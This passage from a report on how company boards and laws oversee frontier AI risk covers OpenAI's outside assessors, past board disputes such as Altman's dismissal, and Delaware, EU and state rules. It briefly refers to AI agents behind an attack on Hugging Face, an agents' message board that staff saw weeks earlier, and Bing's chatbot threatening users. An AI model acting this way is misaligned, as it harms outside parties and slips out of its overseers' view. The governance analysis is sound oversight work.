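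Disagreements about redactions could end similarly. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Accounts of the agreements mention no arbitrator to decide whether a request is really about confidentiality. Apollo's remedy is to tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

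These accounts also mention no right for assessors to report to the Safety and Security Committee, which is a serious gap. OpenAI has reasons to keep trade secrets and security flaws out of public reports, but those reasons do not apply to its directors, who must keep such information confidential. The committee could easily close the gap by asking for every full report on the day management receives it, along with a list of what OpenAI withheld from the assessors.

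### Does this amount to employee-like access?

Critics say OpenAI has given much less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read Slack, which OpenAI's employees use to message one another. She thought only two of the four assessors could speak to employees. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

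Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine is not a neutral critic, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its objection rests largely on terms that OpenAI and the assessors announced themselves. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed.

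thezvi raises the most important objection for a board, noting that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could find that a model behaves well without learning that staff had ignored three alarms while training it. Transluce's second assessment, planned for early 2027, would come closer to checking this, because OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results affect release decisions.

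OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. CNA reported that AI companies also worry that assessors could carry secrets to competitors. This fear is reasonable and explains the escorts and the company-owned devices. But OpenAI lets assessors see source code under these precautions, and the same precautions could protect Slack messages equally well.

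The lack of an industry standard only partly excuses OpenAI, because METR had suggested one in October. It proposed that assessors of unreleased models have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". OpenAI could have adopted that as a goal and explained each exception. Still, no law required the company to give assessors any access, and thezvi is right that the agreements are a welcome first step but don't fulfil the pledge.

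Anthropic's record on its own pledge is harder to judge because the company seems not to have published a comparable set of agreements. Outsiders cannot yet tell which of the two companies has come closer to employee-level access. METR lists four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or monitoring systems between October 2025 and May 2026, but all of them came before the pledge. Anthropic's Trust already has a say in who reviews the company's Risk Reports, and OpenAI's committee could ask for the same say in choosing embedded assessors.

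### What directors should see before they vote

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that outside assessments can complement a company's governance but do not replace it. Directors still have to decide whether to approve a release or a large training run, and they should refuse if they have seen only a summary.

Directors should also get the raw results, including which version of the model the testers used, how many attempts they made and which safeguards were on. No director can read everything, and AI agents may not summarise it reliably. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who used AI agents to help analyse the Hugging Face transcripts, wrote that their output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", Mother Jones reported. A director could instead ask for the ten transcripts that worried the testers most, plus ten that someone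 outside the project picked at random. The random ones would make it harder for management to show her only the good cases.

Directors should read dissenting opinions in the dissenters' own words. OpenAI's guidelines for training already call for a dissent report on each major run, so the committee would only have to ask for a copy and the training team's reply. Before a release, it could ask each senior tester to state in writing whether they would go ahead. If nobody objects to a plainly risky launch, the directors should find out whether anyone felt free to object.

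The directors also need a list of every unresolved incident, with the date, the person responsible and what staff still do not understand. California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI, ITPro reported. OpenAI may dispute that count, but directors who hear only about the incidents that management considers serious could easily miss a pattern. An incident should stay on the list until someone explains why the model behaved as it did, even if staff have repaired the damage. Under that rule, the message board that a team saw in May would still have been on the list on 7 July, when OpenAI resumed testing.

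Finally, the directors should talk to the people who did the tests, including any outside assessors, without executives present. It would be especially useful to ask the testers what they did not have time to test and what result would have made them recommend against going ahead. These meetings should be routine, so that employees who are invited are not seen as troublemakers.

A board voting on a training run has to rely on weaker evidence, because the new model does not exist yet. The test results will come from earlier or smaller models, so the list of incidents and the dissenting opinions deserve more weight.

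OpenAI's committee can probably insist on all of this already. Its chair testified that requests for information had delayed releases many times, and the committee could decline to vote until it had everything it asked for. If a company doesn't need its directors' approval for a release, they would have to object on the grounds that the evidence was incomplete.

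## What happened when boards opposed their companies?

A committee that will not vote until it has the evidence relies on management to wait. Few boards at technology companies have tested whether management will wait in an open dispute, and the disputes on record were over matters as different as a drone and a chief executive's job. Each outcome depended on the board's formal powers, what the board tried, and how executives, employees and investors responded.

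### Google's external council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in late March 2019. Its eight outside members could advise on questions such as facial recognition, but they could not delay or block anything. Google planned four meetings that year, but the council held none, so it never had a chance to oppose the company.

The opposition came from Google's employees. More than 2,000 signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, from the council because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member ran a drone company, which revived an older argument about Google's work for the military. One of the other members resigned. Google shut the council down a week after announcing it, according to Schuett and colleagues.

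After Google closed the council, only the company's internal reviews remained. The closure caused Google some embarrassment but little other harm, because nobody had come to depend on the council. If it had given useful advice for a year, it would have had defenders, and Google might have replaced one or two members instead of dismissing all eight. The episode also showed that employees can bring down an oversight board as easily as they can support one.

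### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Taser stun weapons and most of the body cameras that American police wear. Its AI Ethics Board could only advise, but the company had promised to consult it. This arrangement worked fairly well for about three years. In their resignation letter, *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022), the members credit the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and getting the company to withdraw a tool that collected social media data.

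Axon then asked the board to assess a Taser-armed drone that police would use only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The members studied the idea for more than a year and concluded that it would be easy to abuse, according to The Record. In spring 2022 they voted 8–4 against even a small trial. Knowing that Axon might go ahead anyway, they also specified the controls that a responsible trial would need.

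A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools. The board had never considered that use. Its chair, Barry Friedman, had begged Smith not to go public without consulting the board, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Smith responded to the criticism by arguing that the idea belonged in the public debate on school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

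Nine members resigned on 6 June. (Schuett and colleagues give the board's size as eleven and Police Magazine gives it as thirteen, but the 8–4 vote means it had at least twelve.) Axon paused the project around then, and Smith admitted the company's passion for stopping mass shootings had led it to move quickly.

The resignations and the public criticism around them therefore achieved in days what the vote had not. But members who resign give up their say in later decisions. When Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones for police and military use, in July 2023, the members most likely to ask about weapons had been gone for a year.

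Axon set up a replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, in September 2022. The Markup found that an Axon executive led the council, that it reviewed a limited number of products a year, and that its website did not include public reports or its operating principles. Mentions of the old board and its reports had apparently disappeared from Axon's site. Axon (2026) still lists the council as an advisory body that gives the company's directors "insight" into responsible technology.

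Investors do not seem to have punished Axon. One shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, proposed that Axon stop developing the drones and called the episode a failure of management's self-governance. Axon's revenue rose from $1.19 billion in 2022 to $2.78 billion in 2025. Axon may have lost some sales because of the dispute, but its revenue grew too much for any loss to show.

Axon said in 2023 that it had shipped no Taser drones and was still exploring the idea. Two years later its president, Josh Isner, again described Taser drones that would wait on school roofs and fly at a gunman, with police deciding whether to use force. This comes from an interview summary, TBPN Digest's *Axon president Josh Isner on AI-powered policing, the $630M Prepared acquisition* (2025), so the details may be inexact. In November 2026, Axon agreed to a $1.2 billion deal to distribute Skydio's drones to American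 and Canadian police, according to Roebuck (2026), *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S*. Axon does not appear to have sold an armed drone.

Another company moved into schools first. *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (DroneXL, 2026) compares the company's product with the one Axon dropped. Under the name Campus Guardian Angel, the company plans to test drones in eight schools in Florida and Georgia, with pilots in Texas who would fire pepper balls at an attacker or ram him. Nobody has ever used the drones in a real shooting, according to *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026). Axon's board could slow Axon down, but it did not advise this competitor and had no influence over it.

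Even the board's clearest success lasted only about six years. In December 2025, Sentinel Colorado reported that Axon had begun testing facial recognition on the cameras of about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, with watch lists of roughly 7,000 people. Smith called it early-stage research and said the technology had become much more accurate. That could be a good reason to revisit the decision, but Friedman complained that Axon had not published the evaluations that would let anyone check. His board could at least have asked for them if it still existed.

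### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's leaders tried to secure their independence before any dispute over a particular model arose. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, the terms included an ethics board. Over the following years they negotiated for much greater independence through a separate legal structure like those nonprofits use, so that no single corporation would control the very powerful AI they hoped to build.

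DeepMind had almost no formal power to insist on greater autonomy, because Google already owned it. Google was also covering DeepMind's losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks about autonomy and that DeepMind's staff had been told the month before. Oversight of DeepMind's work would fall largely to senior Google executives. DeepMind kept its internal review procedures, but they offered no protection against Google.

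The founders' best chance to obtain legal independence was probably in 2014, when Google wanted to buy the company and they could still refuse to sell. By 2021 they were asking Google to give up control of a company it had bought and funded for seven years. An AI company that intends to give a board binding powers faces the same problem with its investors, who will demand less in return for accepting those powers if they know about them before they invest.

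DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee had a better experience with the protein-prediction system AlphaFold. The committee had to consider whether publishing the system and its predictions could help someone design a harmful protein. DeepMind wrote in 2022 that it had consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields such as biology, biosecurity and human rights before releasing the code and a free database of predicted structures in 2021.

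The AlphaFold case is reasonable evidence that an internal board can improve a decision when it starts early and the company wants its advice, but weaker evidence that the committee could have stopped a release. Publishing AlphaFold brought DeepMind great scientific prestige, the experts did not find a danger serious enough to outweigh the benefits, and no one has described the committee asking for anything management was unwilling to give.

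### The joint safety board of Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board with representatives of both companies. It had more formal authority than Axon's board, because the companies were supposed to get its approval before they made a powerful new OpenAI model available to the public.

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an early form of the then-unreleased GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that the joint board had not approved the test. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used the model, then confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

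Microsoft went ahead with the test without asking the board, so the board did not oppose it. OpenAI's own directors learned of the test by accident. The journalist Keach Hagey, who published a biography of Altman in 2025, writes that an employee stopped one director in a corridor after a six-hour meeting and asked whether they knew about the breach. Neither Altman nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned it in the meeting.

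Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Her request was thus a more effective check than the approval rule, although it revealed the problem only afterwards.

No public penalty followed the Indian test. When Microsoft launched the new Bing widely in February 2023, the chatbot insulted and threatened some users. A proper review might have caught this, though testers at the time paid little attention to very long conversations, where the worst behaviour appeared. The more basic weakness was that Microsoft could run the model without the board's approval. If OpenAI had kept the model off Microsoft's public servers until the board approved it, Microsoft could not have skipped the review by failing to ask for it.

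### Why OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had more legal power than any of these boards. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) explains that OpenAI had raised money since 2019 through a for-profit company that capped investors' returns, but that the nonprofit's board still controlled that company and was supposed to put the mission before those returns. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. The directors could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote without any shareholder's permission.

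That magazine article draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, who conducted more than 300 interviews, including with over 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees. The article describes an early example of the problem that later divided the board. After the 2019 deal with Microsoft, some members of Dario Amodei's team at OpenAI believed Microsoft had obtained more access to the technology than Altman had told them.

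By autumn 2023 the board had six members: Altman, Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three people from outside the company, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz write in The New Yorker that Sutskever sent the three outsiders secret memos and told one of them that he did not think Altman should "have his finger on the button" (the article's opening is reposted in ephektikoi's *Link*, 2026). According to Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, the memos included about seventy pages of Slack messages, and Sutskever sent them in a form that would disappear because he was afraid of Altman.

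Toner gave five examples of Altman's conduct in a 2024 podcast, which *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* examines one by one. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, a claim reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She also said Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund and had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety procedures. ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup* reports that two executives had also brought the board evidence of what they called "psychological abuse".

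For oversight of extreme risks, the claim about safety procedures matters most. If a chief executive tells the directors that a safety review has taken place when it has not, every later decision that relies on his word becomes doubtful. A board can tolerate a chief executive who forgets to mention a product launch, particularly one the company expected to be minor.

The directors also had reason to hurry. Altman had tried to remove Toner over a research paper she co-wrote, which compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Willison (2023) quotes the writer Gwern, who thought the paper was a pretext and that removing her would have given Altman a majority. Altman would have gained that majority if Sutskever was still voting with him and Brockman. The six directors would have been split three to three, which would explain why they could not agree on new members. Without Toner, Altman's side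 would have had three votes to two, enough to fill every empty seat.

Once Sutskever changed sides, the board was four to two against Altman. That was enough to dismiss him, but the majority depended on Sutskever, who had been Altman's ally until recently and worked every day with people who still were.

### Four days in November

| Date in 2023 | What the board did | What others did |
|---|---|---|
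| 17 November | Dismissed Altman by video call and removed Brockman as chair; made chief technology officer Mira Murati interim chief executive | Brockman resigned; Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public |
| 18–19 November | Negotiated over Altman's return, then appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive | Investors and executives pressed the directors to resign |
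| 20 November | Kept to its decision | Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new research group; more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow them |
| 21 November | Agreed to bring Altman back under a new board | Employees and investors welcomed the agreement |

In its public statement, the board said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. According to Zvi's summary of The New Yorker's account, Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco and spent more than 12 hours a day on calls. On one call, the directors pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception, and he told them he could not change his personality.

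The staff letter demanded that the directors reinstate Altman and resign. The signatories said they might otherwise join him at Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Murati signed first, although she had reported problems with Altman's management to the board. Sutskever also signed, three days after telling Altman he was fired, and wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions.

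Even without Sutskever, the other three directors had enough votes to keep Altman out and retain full legal control of the company, but it might have had only about 70 employees left.

Toner later told The Wall Street Journal that a company lawyer had warned the directors that they would breach their duties if OpenAI collapsed. Fortune (2023) reports that she called this an "intimidation tactic". She answered that the nonprofit's duty was to its mission, and that Sam Altman's dismissal was meant to make OpenAI better able to achieve it. In sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, Sutskever recalled executives telling the board that losing the company would be inconsistent with the mission. He said Toner had answered that it could be consistent.

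She may have been right about the law. If a company is about to build something that could kill a great many people, closing it can serve humanity better than letting it succeed. But if OpenAI had closed, most of its researchers would have gone to Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no authority over them and the same work would probably have continued. The threat of closing the company was therefore much weaker than if the staff had had nowhere else to go.

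### What was left of the board

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman did not immediately get his seat back, and he accepted an outside investigation. The nonprofit kept its legal control. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in 2024.

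The law firm WilmerHale completed the investigation in March 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. It found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary also said that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust rather than from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Altman rejoined the board on the day OpenAI published the summary.

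According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley objected that OpenAI had not explained how the firm reached its view and had not shared the report inside or outside the company. Without the report, nobody can tell whether the investigators found the examples of inaccurate safety information to be false, or true but not serious enough, a difference that would matter to the next board.

Taylor and Summers later cited the review to argue that no safety concern had justified the dismissal. Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, answers that the old directors had complained about a lack of candour and had never claimed an immediate safety emergency. Toner made the same complaint in an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF News, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, saying that the board was not getting the information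 it needed to do its job and could not do it with a chief executive it did not trust.

### Would a better explanation have worked?

The directors may well have lost because they handled the dismissal badly. They gave employees only one vague sentence to explain the removal of a popular leader. Almost three weeks later, Toner still would not explain the decision in detail, as Al-Sibai noted in *Ex-OpenAI Board Member Refuses to Say Why She Fired Sam Altman*. The directors had not prepared Microsoft or found a lasting successor, and their interim chief executive was soon working to bring Altman back.

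Sutskever's testimony supports this reading. He said that the process had been rushed, that the board was inexperienced, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He also conceded that much of his evidence was second-hand, largely from Murati, and that he had not checked all of it with the people involved. When a board's case against one executive relies on another's account, the board needs to know whether the second executive will repeat that account in public.

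Toner has said the directors believed Altman would do everything he could to stop them if he had any warning, so they told almost no one except their lawyers. They also had to protect employees who had spoken to them in confidence. But these reasons explain their secrecy before the vote better than their silence after it. On the first afternoon, they could have published a few examples that identified no one, such as the missing safety approvals.

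Others think no explanation would have been enough, because too many people stood to lose money. Investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Suppose an employee's shares were worth $1 million with Altman and $200,000 without him. Even if her signature had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the outcome, signing was worth $800 to her in expectation and had almost no downside. Refusing could have hurt her if Altman returned and remembered who had not signed.

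An OpenAI employee with shares had a reason to sign the letter threatening to leave, but actually leaving would have put her shares at risk, whatever happened to Altman. Microsoft largely removed that obstacle when its chief technology officer publicly promised to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who joined. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI, but its offer made the employees' threat credible to the directors.

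Suppose OpenAI could have kept going with 60% of its staff, or about 460 people. Around 70 had not signed, so the board would have needed to persuade about 390 of the 700 signatories (56%) to stay. That is a large share, but persuading them was not obviously impossible. Toner has said employees heard that the only choices were Altman's return with a new board or the destruction of the company. A respected new chief executive with guaranteed funding could have given them a third option.

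Murati and Sutskever both signed the employees' letter, which is the strongest evidence against the idea that a better explanation would have helped the board. They knew the case against Altman better than anyone else and had supplied most of it. They seem to have concluded that the company would not survive without him, and fuller public reasons would not have changed that by themselves.

Better preparation would probably have helped the board more than a better explanation. If Murati had agreed in advance to stay and defend the decision, and investors had promised to complete the share sale under a new chief executive, the letter would have been much harder to organise. The directors could also have started with smaller steps, such as commissioning an outside investigation, demanding written proof of every safety approval, or insisting on filling the empty seats. Each step might have alerted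 Altman, but it would have given the board a documented dispute to show the staff. OpenAI's present committee also has the power to delay a single model, which lets directors object without asking employees to choose between them and the chief executive.

### What separates the outcomes

| Case | The board's formal power | What others could do without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council, 2019 | To advise | Close it at little cost | Closed before its first meeting |
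| Axon and facial recognition, 2019 | To advise | Sell the feature and accept the criticism | Axon held back for about six years |
| Axon's drone, 2022 | To advise, with a promise of consultation | Announce the product anyway | Project paused and later revived, with most of the board gone |
| DeepMind's bid, to 2021 | None over Google | Keep ownership and funding | Google ended the talks |
| AlphaFold, 2021 | To review the release within the company | Overrule it | Release after wide consultation |
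| Microsoft–OpenAI safety board, 2022 | To approve deployments | Run a test without asking | Test went ahead |
| OpenAI's directors, 2023 | To dismiss the chief executive | Move the staff and their work to Microsoft | Altman returned in four days |

Formal power predicts these results poorly. OpenAI's board had the most power and lost the most completely, while Axon's advisers kept a profitable feature off the market for years. But OpenAI's directors were attempting something far harder. A board that asked only for small things would have a better record than one that confronted its chief executive, though it might prevent less harm.

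Timing explains more, because an objection is harder for a company to accept the longer it has been building plans around what the board opposes. Axon's board objected to facial recognition before the company had customers who relied on it, and DeepMind's committee began its work before the release of AlphaFold. By the time Axon's members resigned over the drone, Smith had tied his public reputation to it. OpenAI's directors acted when the company was worth tens of billions of dollars and hundreds of employees were about to sell shares.

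The boards that lost also depended on companies or employees that had other options. Google could fund its own reviews, Microsoft could run the model itself, and OpenAI's employees could take jobs at Microsoft. A board can reduce this dependence before a dispute starts. For example, it could ask major investors to agree in writing not to hire the company's staff in bulk during a safety dispute. However, competition law may restrict such agreements, and investors who had already invested would have little reason to sign.

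These cases are a poor sample of what oversight boards do, because resignations and dismissals make the news, while an executive who changes a plan after a difficult meeting has no reason to announce it. Suppose that boards raise 50 objections, and companies accept 40 and reject 10. If the public hears about one of the accepted objections and six of the rejected ones, boards will appear to succeed 14% of the time when they actually succeed 80% of the time. The two delays that OpenAI's committee formally requested are publicly known only because its chair had to testify in court.

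Failures can also go unreported. If an employee had not stopped a director in a corridor, the board might never have heard about the test in India, and the public might still think that every early version of GPT-4 had gone through review.

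## What do law and public agreements require of these boards?

OpenAI's directors heard about the unapproved test in India only because an employee met one of them in a corridor. Delaware law expects directors to arrange something more reliable. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, like most large American corporations, so their directors had a duty to oversee serious risks before any legislature passed a law about AI. (Microsoft is a Washington company, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so other states' rules apply to their boards.)

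Newer rules in Europe and some American states apply directly to AI companies. In September 2026, six companies also promised President Trump that a committee of their directors would oversee their safety controls.

### The duty to oversee central risks

The Delaware duty takes its name from Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, approved a modest settlement and wrote that directors must try to make sure that information about lawbreaking reaches them. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). A claimant has to show one of two things:

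1. The directors utterly failed to set up any system of reporting or controls.
2. They set one up but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring clear warnings.

Either way, the claimant must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their job. Carelessness isn't enough, and most large companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for it. Allen thought this kind of claim might be the hardest in corporate law to win.

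For two decades courts dismissed nearly all such claims. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is an example of a strong one. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had known of positive tests, but the shareholder alleged that the directors had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it to them. Blue Bell answered that it had safety manuals and government inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because those arrangements were for management, and the directors had made no evident effort to oversee a central risk for a company with one product.

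In 2021, the Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to aircraft safety when it allowed a shareholder lawsuit against Boeing's directors to continue. Two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the directors did not discuss it regularly, and that after the first crash they treated the matter largely as a public relations problem.

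The judges decided only that the allegations, if true, would be enough to support a claim, not that the directors had done anything wrong. Both cases then settled, Blue Bell's for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with experience in safety and to create an ombudsman's office for its staff, changes that may have benefited passengers more than the money did.

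### Why such claims seldom succeed

The claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder who wants to bring it must first show that at least half of the directors could not judge it impartially. She needs specific facts to show this, and she must find them before she can question anyone under oath. Her best way to find them is usually to use her right to inspect the company's records. In 2025, Delaware narrowed that right, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, which would probably not include a warning that someone gave only in conversation.

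Suppose a shareholder sued OpenAI's directors over the attack on Hugging Face. Under the first test, she would have to explain away the Safety and Security Committee, which has existed since 2024. Even if the committee heard about releases but not about internal tests, that would be a serious gap rather than an utter failure. Under the second test, she would need evidence that the directors knew about the warnings of May and June, because they could not have consciously ignored warnings they never heard about.

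The law therefore gives directors a good reason to set up a reporting system but less reason to make it work well. The Dodd-Frank Act had a similar result at American banks, which set up risk committees without any measurable fall in risk.

A case about the software company SolarWinds shows how low the standard can be. Hackers hid malicious code in its product and reached thousands of its customers. Shareholders complained that neither of the two board committees responsible for cybersecurity had reported to the full board about it for roughly two years before the attack came to light. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022. It criticized the directors' performance but saw no bad faith. It also noted that most successful claims involved a company breaking the law, while SolarWinds had been the victim of someone else's crime.

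A dangerous AI training run that breaks no law is closer to a business risk, which Delaware judges usually leave to directors, while a run that breaks a safety statute is closer to what happened at Blue Bell. New AI laws may therefore strengthen shareholders' claims even if those laws do not mention directors.

It also matters how much of the company's business depends on AI. AI safety is as central to Anthropic as food safety was to the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so their directors could more easily argue that they had other central risks to watch.

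The main limit of this duty is that directors owe it to the company and its shareholders. Boeing's settlement went to Boeing, and the families of the dead had to bring their own claims. If a company caused a disaster that killed thousands of people who owned no shares, a successful suit would compensate the company. The compensation might also be tiny compared with the harm. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which a group of nonprofits brought against five AI developers.

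### What public benefit status adds

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations. Their directors have to weigh profit, the company's stated mission, and the interests of people its conduct affects, as NDTV Profit explains in Anthropic's case.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate the difference between an ordinary corporation and a public benefit corporation. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, he argues that Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the effect on the forum. Similarly, Anthropic's directors can cite the company's mission to defend a costly delay.

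Directors can defend a risky release in much the same way. Delaware law treats the balancing duty as met if directors made an informed decision, had no personal interest in it and did not choose something that no person of sound judgement would approve. A director could say that the model would speed up medical research, and a judge would be unlikely to second-guess her. Experts told Boston 25 News that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thinks the real test will come when providing that benefit becomes expensive.

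The public cannot enforce the duty. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to outsiders merely because they would benefit from the company's purpose. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Since Anthropic listed, any fairly wealthy investor who cares about safety has been able to buy enough shares to bring such a suit. OpenAI is not listed, and at the valuation implied by its nonprofit's stake in September, 2% would cost roughly $15 billion.

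There is almost no experience with public benefit corporations as large as Anthropic. Earlier listed ones include the glasses retailer Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, neither of which has had to decide whether to withhold a product that might kill people.

### The European code of practice

The European Union has published the most detailed official account of who should oversee AI risk. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for developers of the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

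Signatories must define who is responsible for severe risks at every level of the company and give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code sets out an arrangement that regulators will presume to be adequate:

- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of directors, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** of the risks belongs to executives who run the relevant business, such as the head of research.
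- **Support and monitoring** belong to at least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate.

This is close to the three lines of defence, with a board committee above them. It would affect companies whose safety chief reports to the person in charge of the next launch. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does not fit neatly into this structure because the role has duties in both the first and second lines. But companies may choose a different arrangement if they can show that it works.

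Signatories also agree to promote a culture in which employees can challenge decisions about risk. For example, the code suggests telling staff about the whistleblower policy every year and not punishing anyone who reports a concern to the authorities in good faith.

This part of the code does not give the overseeing committee a veto over releases. A committee that met twice a year and read a summary might technically qualify. The provision on resources is more promising for directors, because a committee without staff could cite it when asking management for them.

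The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. No American state's AI safety law allows fines close to that size.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier safety framework. The framework must describe the internal governance that will put it into practice, but the company decides what that governance is. A company could give a board committee the final decision on every dangerous model or leave directors out entirely.

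The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. A board's powers can therefore become legally enforceable once the company writes them into its framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to describe them vaguely. If the company writes that a committee "must approve" each launch, a single launch without approval could break the law. If it writes that the committee "may" oversee the company's judgements, which is the word OpenAI uses, the commitment would be hard to break.

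SB 53's whistleblower protections do more to keep directors informed. A large developer must give certain employees an anonymous way to report that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. The company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. Employers may not punish these employees for going to the attorney general or federal authorities, and an employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

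This is the only one of the American AI laws discussed here that clearly requires staff warnings to reach directors, but it has two weaknesses. First, it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who came across the agents' message board while fixing something else might not qualify. Second, warnings may reach directors too late. If an employee had filed a report when the first warning appeared in late May, about 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face, a quarterly report to the directors would have had about a 50% chance (46/91) of arriving in time. A board could ask to see serious reports within a day or two.

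New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given directors a clear legal question to ask before a launch. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the bill closer to California's law. The final law requires developers to publish a framework that covers their internal governance and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

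The RAISE Act gives boards no specific role, but its reporting deadline could still help directors. A company that must report to the state within three days has little excuse for informing its own board later. Directors could ask for a copy of each report when it is sent.

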